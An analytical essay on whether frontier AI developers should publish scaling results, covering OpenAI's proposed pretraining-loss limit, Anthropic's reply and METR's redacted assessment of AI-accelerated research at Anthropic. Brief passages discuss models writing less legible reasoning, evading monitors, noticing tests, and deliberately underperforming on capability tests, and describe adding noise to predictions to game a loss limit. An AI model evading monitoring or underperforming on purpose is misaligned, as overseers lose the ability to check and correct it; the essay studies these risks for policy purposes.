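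The opposite problem arises when a disclosure is useful only if everyone takes part. A shared limit on loss, for example, would require comparable measurements from every frontier developer. If five developers each have a 16% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial exchange to be harmful, there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses and blocks the exchange. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reverse form of the same curse.

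Developers may also stay silent even when none of them has misjudged anything. Suppose publishing its losses reduces a developer's competitive advantage by 1 unit, and each disclosure is worth 0.4 units to each of five developers, including the one that publishes, because it makes safety limits easier to agree on. A developer that publishes alone ends up 0.6 units worse off. If all five publish, each gains 2 units and gives up 1, so all are better off. One developer can help by going first, especially if the others expect to follow. In November 2026, Pachocki decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of informing competitors. Kaplan released Anthropic's curve 12 days later and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

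Which problem a developer faces depends on whether one release is enough to have the full effect. It is for a training recipe, so the most optimistic developer can cause all the harm by publishing alone. Loss figures can be compared only if several developers release them, so the most reluctant developer can prevent most of the benefit by withholding its own.

A developer can't take back a publication, and Wasil and colleagues also treat this as a reason for caution. It is a good argument for withholding a recipe. It is a weaker argument for withholding a recent loss figure, because the figure can warn people about a coming model, and that warning loses its value if it arrives after the model does.

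### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A leading developer often has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold information. In October 2026, Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That aim could reflect concern about a race or a desire to protect trade secrets.

A company's motive for withholding a result doesn't change how much harm publishing it would do, and a company can be right to withhold a dangerous result even if its reasons are selfish. But outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own estimate of the danger, so it matters whether the company would gain by exaggerating that danger.

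Some early policies gave safety as the main reason for withholding research. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Later that year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to align powerful AI with human interests, decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. It feared that some of its ideas could help others build more capable AI. This reason is easy to believe, because MIRI had no AI product to protect and publishing would have helped it recruit researchers and persuade donors. But such broad secrecy also meant that outsiders couldn't judge whether the hidden work was dangerous or even useful.

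The companies are harder to judge. According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI progress. That same year Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. In April 2025, though, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, and the researchers it interviewed said the company was protecting its competitive position.

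A company's later account of its motives isn't reliable either. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, in stages because it feared misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI later described this as outsized caution, based on the belief that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the discussions about the release, disputed this and said the staged release was entirely consistent with the gradual approach OpenAI now favours. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to what a developer does, and to reasons it wrote down at the time, than to later explanations.

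The best test of a developer's stated reason for withholding a result is whether it also withholds the result from people who couldn't use it to compete. An evaluator that trains no frontier models can't turn a training recipe into a rival product, so a developer that fears only acceleration has little reason to refuse an evaluator with good security, while one that fears criticism or regulation has more. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which makes Anthropic's explanation more credible. Refusal doesn't prove a commercial motive, because each additional reader could leak the result. Refusal is more suspicious when the information is nearly useless to rivals, such as the total compute of a model the developer released a year ago.

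Another useful check is whether the developer ever withholds good news, even though publishing it could help it recruit and raise money. A developer that releases impressive curves at product launches but calls disappointing ones hazardous is probably thinking about its reputation. OpenAI's loss chart is ambiguous by this standard. Don't Worry About the Vase thanks OpenAI for publishing it "at a real cost to itself", but the chart also showed investors that OpenAI's pretraining was improving much faster than before.

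If a developer withholds its scaling results because it thinks faster progress is dangerous, it should also be willing to limit its own progress. It could make this explanation more convincing by committing in advance to use the extra months gained by withholding for safety, for example by delaying a more capable model until certain tests are complete.

Outsiders cannot easily infer a developer's motive from a time limit on withholding results, because the same limit can suit either one. A six-month embargo is long enough to preserve a commercial advantage, but it would also remove most of the value of a threefold saving in compute, which is worth about seven months to a rival at the central rate.

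Wasil and colleagues recommend procedures that would make motives easier to check. A developer would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before deciding whether to publish, and a board including safety and security staff would review the decision. The developer would store unpublished findings in a private, time-stamped repository. Researchers could later prove that they had found something first, so they would have less reason to publish immediately. The company would also have a written record of why it did not publish.

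### Three results compared

We can apply the formula at the start of this section to three results: a series of losses by date, an allocation rule and a full recipe. We assume the developer has no spare lead, so each month a rival gains leaves one month less for safety work.

The loss series saves rivals no experiments, so suppose it only encourages them, which advances them by half a month. Suppose the allocation rule offers a threefold saving worth 2.1 months, as in the earlier worked example, and the recipe offers a tenfold saving. The tenfold saving is worth at most 15.4 months, or 4.8 after accounting for the same publication delay and the same chances that the rival already has the method or soon learns it.

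The other inputs are invented. If outsiders act on the loss series, it gives them three months of useful warning, while the rule and the recipe each give two. If a result is published, the chance that someone acts on it is 30% for the loss series or the rule, but only 20% for the recipe, because few people could interpret it. If a result is shown only to a single overseer, the chance is 20% for the rule or the recipe, but only 10% for the loss series, because most of the forecasters and lawmakers who need it wouldn't see it. Anything shown to the overseer has a 5% chance of reaching a rival.

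| Result | Months a rival gains | Months of warning | Net gain if published | Net gain if shown to one overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss by date | 0.5 | 3 | +0.4 | +0.28 |
| Allocation rule | 2.1 | 2 | −1.5 | +0.30 |
| Full recipe | 4.8 | 2 | −4.4 | +0.16 |

Publishing the allocation rule, for example, gives 0.3 × 2 − 2.1 = −1.5, and disclosing it confidentially gives 0.2 × 2 − 0.05 × 2.1 ≈ 0.30.

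On these figures, the developer should publish the loss series. If the chance of outsiders acting usefully on it fell below one in six, publication would do more harm than good. Forecasters can use the series immediately, as Cotra and Denain did within two days of OpenAI's post, but a better forecast helps only if someone changes a plan because of it. Pachocki's proposal would give the series a clearer use. As Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Without such a commitment or a law, a regulator might see the loss falling and have no power to respond.

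The developer should share the allocation rule with an overseer in confidence, but this depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it is 12 months ahead and needs six months for safety work. The rule could give a rival at most 4.4 months, leaving a lead of 7.6 months. Publishing would then take no time away from safety work and would have a net gain of 0.6 months. The developer should also publish if rivals already have the rule. Without a lead to spare, it could publish once the expected gain to rivals had fallen below 0.6 months.

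The recipe should go only to an evaluator who can keep it secret. A 12-month lead wouldn't change this, because a rival could gain more than 12 months from the recipe. Confidential disclosure stops being worthwhile if the chance of a leak exceeds 0.4/4.8, or about 8%. Two evaluators, each with a 5% chance of leaking, would bring the total to almost 10%, so the second would have to contribute something the first could not. A developer can reduce the risk by letting the evaluator read the recipe only on the developer's own computers. It should also ask what the evaluator could do after finding a problem. An evaluator who isn't allowed to warn anyone provides no benefit in this calculation, so even a small chance of a leak is too much.

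## Publishing the measurements but not the methods

A developer that publishes its losses but keeps its methods secret still has to choose what to include in its charts. Most choices that hide information from rivals also hide information from the forecasters and regulators the charts are meant to help.

| Choice | A cautious option | What it hides | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Pretraining loss only | What the finished model can do | Whether pretraining is improving |
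| Test text | The company's own private text | How its models compare with rivals' | The company's own trend |
| Horizontal axis | Date | Training budget and efficiency | The pace of improvement |
| Horizontal axis | Compute as a fraction of one model's | The absolute budget | The return on extra compute |
| Delay | Publish six months late | Models in development | An older part of the trend |
| Detail | Released models only | Unreleased models and abandoned runs | Models that outsiders can test anyway |

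The harm from a delay is the easiest to estimate. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If the company had withheld each figure for six months, its November 2026 chart would have ended in May, only three months after the bend, and the newest loss on it would have been about 0.08 too high. That is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's loss and the loss at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. The delay would have made little difference to rivals, because they can't use a list of losses to train a better model. Delaying publication therefore makes much more sense for a method, which rivals may find for themselves in the meantime, than for a loss and its date.

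### GPT-4's loss without its recipe

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known early example. It contains a chart of final loss against training compute for GPT-4 and the much smaller models that OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at any partial results from that run.

The compute axis gives fractions of GPT-4's compute, so GPT-4 itself is at 1. A reader can measure the slope of such a curve without learning the budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a ten-thousandth of the compute has a loss 1.0 above the floor that no model can get below, and the large model's loss is 0.4 above it. The exponent is then

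s = log(1.0/0.4) / log(10,000) ≈ 0.10,

so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss that is still removable. A rival that works this out knows roughly what return to expect, but not whether OpenAI spent 10^24 FLOP or 10^26. This protection lasts only until someone estimates the budget in another way. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and anyone who accepts that figure can convert the whole axis.

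OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, so nobody else could repeat the test. It had kept that code out of the training data. It gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding its methods, but didn't say how much each mattered. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that week that competition was the more important reason at the time.

OpenAI's choice of what to publish in the GPT-4 Technical Report was a good one for protecting its lead. By 2023 the large developers already believed that loss was predictable, so the chart mostly advertised OpenAI's engineering. It was much less useful to a regulator, because it had no dates and only one full-sized model, so it didn't show how fast OpenAI was improving. GPT-4 had also finished training in August 2022, seven months before the report appeared.

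OpenAI said in the report that it planned to register predictions of various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped other developers would do the same. Public predictions would warn outsiders earlier than any chart of finished models. Rivals would also learn that a large run was about to start, so a developer might prefer to give its predictions only to a regulator.

### OpenAI's chart of November 2026

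By the time Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, the company had changed how it weighed competition against safety. He writes that publication "took some consideration" and that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the competitive concerns, but he doesn't estimate the size of either. Publishing the losses probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position much less than publishing GPT-4's recipe would have in 2023.

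OpenAI now reported dates but not compute, which it had reported without dates in 2023. It again used its own code and left out its methods.

Pachocki chose loss because he thinks AI developers are mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of text. Compression is equivalent to prediction because a program can store a token to which the model gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes up less space. Dividing a loss by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits per token, so GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is 1.30 bits and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is 1.10. If both models split the text in the same way, OpenAI's code would take up about 16% less space when compressed with Astra than with GPT-4o.

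*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the single paragraph that proposes a limit. Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies what developers must achieve before they pass it, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He argues that loss would remain a meaningful measure however much of the research AI systems did themselves. He also expects current alignment auditing methods to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. He wants developers to have shared norms, by the time such models are first used, for evaluating them and for attacking the arguments that they are safe.

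He acknowledges that loss is an imperfect measure. The AI Futures Project's response, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), lists four problems that he raises himself: companies' losses are hard to compare, a loss doesn't correspond to any test that people can act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

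How much a drop in loss means depends on the lowest loss possible. If that floor is 0.65 on OpenAI's code, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 0.06 of the remaining 0.11, more than half. If the floor is 0.30, the same drop removes only 13% of what remains. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be close to the best that pretraining can do on this text, or far from it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the proposal to the White House Accords, in which the companies had agreed to set safety standards and best practices. Mowshowitz wrote in Don't Worry About the Vase that if Anthropic thought loss was a poor metric, it should explain why. He complained that Anthropic had said it preferred to test capabilities but had never named a concrete measure.

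### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan gave Anthropic's explanation four days later, along with the company's loss curve from Claude 1 onwards. Anthropic included unreleased models as recent as November, so it published with almost no delay. It also gave scores on its internal capability index, which OpenAI had not done for its own models. But it withheld its methods and test text, and about training compute it said only that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations.

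Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because a developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, he would also keep it as an early warning, since loss may fall sharply before anyone has thought to test for the resulting new ability. However, he objects to using loss as a limit.

A limit on pretraining would miss gains from reinforcement learning, be easy to evade, and change how developers behave. Kaplan expects that developers who couldn't improve their base models would put smaller, cheaper ones through much heavier reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

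Kaplan thinks this would be the more dangerous way to make progress. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed reinforcement learning tasks to some recent incidents. Kaplan also cites the audit in which misalignment scores fell as base models got stronger.

The audit doesn't quite test his claim. Under a limit, developers would take a weak base model and train it hard until it matched a stronger one, whereas Haiku 5.5 is a smaller model that went through later training with the others. A better experiment would compare two equally capable models, one with a strong base and light reinforcement learning, the other with a weak base and heavy reinforcement learning. Anthropic could run that experiment and publish the misalignment scores without revealing how it trained either model.

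Kaplan accepts that there is also a danger on the other side, because models with stronger bases can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will improve too. This is only a partial answer. A better monitor might catch more bad behaviour from a model's actions alone, but it can't read reasoning that the model never wrote.

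He proposes tracking four measures instead of limiting loss alone: loss, general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how far people remain involved in it. He connects this to a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers wait some days after training a new model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei had also announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

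These measures cover more than loss does, but they also have comparability problems. Anthropic tested its Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configurations available to the public. Its index may therefore somewhat overstate the performance of Claude models relative to OpenAI's.

### Why the two companies' curves can't be compared

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Each company used its own text and its own units, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic was far ahead.

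Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The later pieces of a word are usually easy to guess once the model has seen the first, so the average loss per token is lower. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.760 | 0.475 |
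| Total loss (tokens × loss per token) | 190 | 190 |
| Bits per byte (total ÷ 0.693 ÷ 1,000) | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The two models predict the text equally well. But under a limit of 0.70 per token, company B would already have passed the limit, while company A could keep improving its model.

Tokenization probably can't explain the whole difference between Astra and Fable. If the two models were equally good and the companies had used the same text, Anthropic's tokenizer would have to produce 3.2 tokens for each of OpenAI's, an extremely unusual gap between two modern tokenizers. The rest of the difference must come from the text, the units or the models, and nobody can separate these effects using the published figures.

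Several people at OpenAI quickly replied to the tokenizer objection, saying that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Both points are fair, since measuring per byte removes the problem. Davidmanheim's complaint is more about good faith. A company that proposes a common rule shouldn't leave it to competitors to explain why the first version would favour the company that proposed it.

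### What a common test would fix

Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. Ivanov has already done something similar for open-weight models, using nine datasets grouped into three mixes and a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Ivanov couldn't publish the scraped text because of copyright. Rerunning the scraper might produce slightly different data, so a permanent test would need either licensed text or an organisation that holds the only official copy.

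The holder would also have to keep the text from developers until the test, or it would end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. One solution is to use newly written text for each test. Developers would then have to keep their old base models and run them on the new text too, because otherwise a lower loss could be due to either better models or easier text.

A common test would make the height of the curves meaningful as well as their shape, but developers would still have to agree on what kinds of text to include. Suppose company A has a loss of 0.30 bits per byte on code and 0.60 on prose, and company B has 0.34 and 0.55. On an equal mixture, B is slightly ahead, with 0.445 against 0.450. If code makes up 70% of the test, A is ahead, with 0.390 against 0.403. Ivanov's results suggest that the choice of mixture matters little for tracking large changes over time, but it would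 matter for a limit that two close competitors reached within weeks of each other.

A regulator would learn nothing about reinforcement learning from a test of base models, even a perfect one. The test would also let the companies see more precisely how close they are to one another, which can make a race more dangerous. To reduce that risk, the holder could publish each company's rate of improvement and keep the levels confidential. Forecasters would lose fairly little, but companies that had agreed on a limit would need some way to learn whether anyone had crossed it.

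### Small samples and selected models

OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. Whether this matters depends on the size of the differences being measured. Suppose two models predict the same 400 files, and the difference between their losses varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.04/√400 = 0.002. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The difference between o3 and Astra is 0.141, about 70 standard errors. Unless OpenAI's sample is extremely small, chance didn't produce the bend in its curve.

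Test text leaking into the training data could distort the results more. Suppose 5% of the test text had got into a new model's training data and the model predicted that part perfectly. A loss of 0.80 would fall to 0.76, although the model was no better at predicting anything new. At OpenAI's recent pace, a drop of that size takes about three months. Private code is less likely to leak than text from the internet, but a company that trains coding models has good reason to train them on its own code. Outsiders have to trust that it kept the test files out of the training data.

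Developers can also mislead readers with accurate numbers by choosing which models to include. If OpenAI's chart showed only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss would fall by about 0.017 a year between the first two and by 0.067 a year between the last two. A reader would conclude that progress had sped up about fourfold from early 2025. Using all the released models, Cotra, Denain and their co-author found a sevenfold acceleration from February 2026. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and OpenAI then went back to base models with higher losses for a while. Leaving those models out would hide the flat stretch.

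The dates have a similar problem. According to Raschka, OpenAI's chart places models by release or evaluation date. A model that OpenAI evaluated in November and released in February would appear three months earlier if OpenAI plotted it before release, which makes the end of the curve look steeper. Cotra and Denain's group avoided the problem by leaving the internal model out of its fit. A developer could avoid it by giving the date each model finished pretraining, although rivals would then learn more about its schedule.

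According to Stanciuc, OpenAI had never published these scores before, so outsiders saw no such chart in 2024 and 2025, when the loss hardly moved, and first saw one nine months after it had begun to fall quickly. The timing may be a coincidence, since the rapid fall is also a good reason to propose a limit. But if companies publish only after good years, the public record will make progress look faster and steadier than it is.

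The simplest remedy is for the developer to announce a rule in advance, for instance that it will publish the loss of every base model above a certain amount of compute within 60 days of the end of pretraining, whether or not it plans to release the model. Rivals would also learn less from periods when the developer published nothing, because it would no longer be choosing when to publish.

### Gaming a limit

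A developer that wants to impress investors has an incentive to report low losses when the figures are only used to inform people. Once a limit depends on the figures, the developer has an incentive to report high losses instead. A test that outsiders designed to catch understated losses may not catch overstated ones.

A developer could very easily raise its model's loss by adding a little noise to every prediction. It could multiply each original probability by 0.95 and spread the remaining 5% evenly over the whole vocabulary. The probability of each correct token would fall by about 5%, which adds −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, to the loss. A loss of 0.70 would become 0.75. The model would still rank every possible next token in the same order, and the developer could remove the noise afterwards with a line of code.

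An auditor with access to the model's predictions would notice this trick quickly. Other changes are harder to judge because a developer might make them for honest reasons. Kaplan's examples, reported by 机器之心, include training the model on an additional objective and switching to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of predicting one token after another. Larsen and colleagues add training a model to predict several tokens at a time, or to fill in gaps. They doubt that people would always agree on what counts as gaming.

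They therefore conclude that a limit needs either good faith or technically competent auditors. The auditors would read the pretraining algorithms and datasets to look for anything strange. They might also train the model further to see whether abilities the developer had hidden came back. If a short period of ordinary next-token prediction training took a model from 0.75 to 0.70, the auditors could count it as a 0.70 model. The rule would have to cap the length of this training, because any model will improve with enough of it.

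In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely raise a model's loss while barely hurting the capabilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks a base model's loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. Kaplan thinks a general capability score is harder to game than loss, and he seems to be right about models on sale. But an internal model has no customers, so a developer could make it do badly on capability tests without losing sales.

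A developer that publishes a model's loss only for information can keep its methods secret. But if the loss will be used to decide whether the developer may train a stronger model, outside auditors have to see the training code and data, which are what rivals would most like to have.

### Whether a loss limit would be worth having

Larsen and colleagues favour a limit on loss, but they think other ways of slowing AI down would be better. They consider a simple version, in which companies agree not to train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. It is hard to say when to apply the limit, because loss isn't linked to particular dangers and its floor is unknown. This doesn't trouble them much, because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate and the limit is already needed.

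They worry more about what would continue under the limit, because further training may be enough to turn current base models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build even more capable systems.

Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use, which is an algorithmic overhang. If they later relaxed the limit, or one company broke it, those using the methods could very quickly make up the lost progress. Anyone who stole the methods could also use them to advance very quickly. Stein-Perlman thinks the slowdown would probably end altogether if China stole them, and he would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research.

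Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing down creates some potential for faster progress later. Companies that move compute away from capabilities research can move it back, and companies that delay using a new model can start using it all at once. This overhang makes a limit harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. The companies might also never use up the overhang all at once, either because the limit lasts or because they raise it gradually. A limit that also restricted research on pretraining methods would create less overhang, and Larsen and colleagues would support it much more strongly.

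Their support for the simpler version depends on a reasonable third party judging whether companies comply, and Pachocki doesn't say who that would be. They expect such a judge to notice the worst gaming and improve the rule over time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. Kaplan wants these evaluators to test the strongest internal models before release, and anyone judging compliance with a loss limit would need at least as much access.

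## Showing the evidence to an outside evaluator in confidence

The fullest trial of such outside access so far took place in autumn 2026, when METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind them.

### The terms

The company decides which evaluators see its evidence. Anthropic said on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it wants evaluators who know how to test frontier models and how such tests go wrong. They should also own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic named METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

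The METR team received what Anthropic calls employee-like access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its examples of sensitive information are compute and training details, so scaling results are among the things it most wants to share only in confidence. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got more access than it had expected.

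METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. Under terms METR had set out on 14 October, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

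The right to mention redactions keeps readers from mistaking the published evidence for all the evidence. Suppose an evaluator concludes that progress has doubled, but redactions leave only one benchmark in its report as evidence. A reader who doesn't know about the redactions will assume the conclusion rests on that benchmark alone, and may reject the conclusion as poorly supported or trust the benchmark too much.

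METR had worked under more restrictive terms weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the exceptions noted in that report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

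The heaviest redactions therefore came with the deepest access. An evaluator that sees only a polished risk report has few secrets to reveal, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. If one evaluator sees 10 pieces of evidence and publishes all of them, while another sees 100 and publishes 40, readers of the second report get four times as much evidence despite its 60 redactions.

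### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. That is around 27 weeks of work for one person. It is a serious effort for an outside review, but a small one for investigating a company with so many separate research projects.

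Anthropic gave METR much of what forecasters most want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list: measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of a future model's results. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also saw data on headcount and on how staff used AI.

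METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them, so METR worked from scores that Anthropic had measured. An evaluator in this position can find mistakes in the company's analysis but would have difficulty finding them in the underlying test results. It could partly check those results by testing released models itself and comparing its scores with the company's.

METR learned when most Anthropic employees could start using each model, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. An earlier estimate of the acceleration, in the documentation for a Claude Haiku model, was about 1.7 times. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 and made a lasting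 change of pace more plausible than a one-time gain, such as the one from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspected.

### How much faster

Most of the METR team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said that a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised it. It chose these two figures by judgement and did not calculate them as a confidence interval.

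The calculated part uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite benchmark score that Kaplan later published for the company's models. METR found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and assume a relative difficulty for the benchmark tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well.

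The same test results can support different conclusions about whether AI is speeding up, depending on how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 50%, 75% and 90% of a set of tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, ability rose by 25 points in the first year and 15 in the second, so progress slowed. If most tasks are of middling difficulty and only a few are very hard, those few are much further apart in difficulty. Under the logistic distribution, a common bell-shaped assumption, ability is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. The three models then have abilities of 0, 1.10 and 2.20, so progress was steady.

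When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If understated scores accounted for the whole gap, Anthropic's earlier progress would have been about 36% faster than its scores indicated (1.9/1.4 = 1.36). Brinsa similarly notes that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it is.

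METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. If the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, the figure without AI would be 1.06, and if it is 3 times the old one, the figure would be 1.4. METR said its 80% estimate was substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

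The interviews offered some support for both kinds of explanation. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea took so long, and that with AI they test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

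Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how a twelvefold gain for researchers is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, or 0.5 units. To double the total while compute grows as before, methods must supply 1.5 units, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

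Researchers also need compute for experiments, so speeding up their work without adding compute increases discoveries less than proportionally. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, which means discoveries grow with the square root of labour. To triple discoveries, researchers would have to be nine times as productive. Allowing for some uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner.

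Cotra's productivity multiple of ten is close to the polls' 12, but the agreement is weak evidence. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the half-and-half version of her calculation requires methods to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers to be only 3.2 times as productive. Neither figure can confirm the other, because people are bad at estimating their own productivity and her calculation takes the acceleration as given. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

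### What Anthropic removed

Cotra points out that the published report omits METR's reasons for believing AI is the main cause of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This matters because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Readers can therefore examine some of the evidence that progress has sped up, but very little of the evidence about whether it will speed up further.

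Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its responsible scaling policy, defended the redactions on X. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

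Anthropic's argument is plausible for much of what METR saw. A competitor that knew how Anthropic split its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning could copy the split. An account of which research tasks Claude does well could help another company automate the same tasks. The argument is weaker for totals and rates, such as the number of experiments per researcher before and after a new model. A rival would learn from these that AI assistance works, which every frontier developer already believes.

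Some secrets also lose their value quickly. Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve on 4 December, 29 days after METR's assessment. Outsiders don't know whether the curve was among the redacted measurements. If it was, the company decided within a month to release it, presumably because OpenAI had published a similar curve by then. A redaction could therefore have a date on which the company must either release the information or explain why it is still sensitive.

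An evaluator could also report how much the confidential evidence changed its opinion. Suppose an evaluator gives a 60% probability that progress has sped up by more than half after seeing only the publishable benchmarks, and 85% after seeing the confidential evidence. The odds have risen from 1.5 to 5.7, so the evaluator thinks the confidential evidence is 3.8 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Readers would then know how much they were taking on trust, and competitors would learn nothing about the company's methods. To do this honestly, the evaluator would have to write down the first probability before seeing the confidential evidence.

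Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the benchmarks are only the part of its case it was allowed to present, and that the full case is stronger. METR describes the redacted evidence more cautiously. It says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, but other readers might well interpret the redacted evidence differently from METR.

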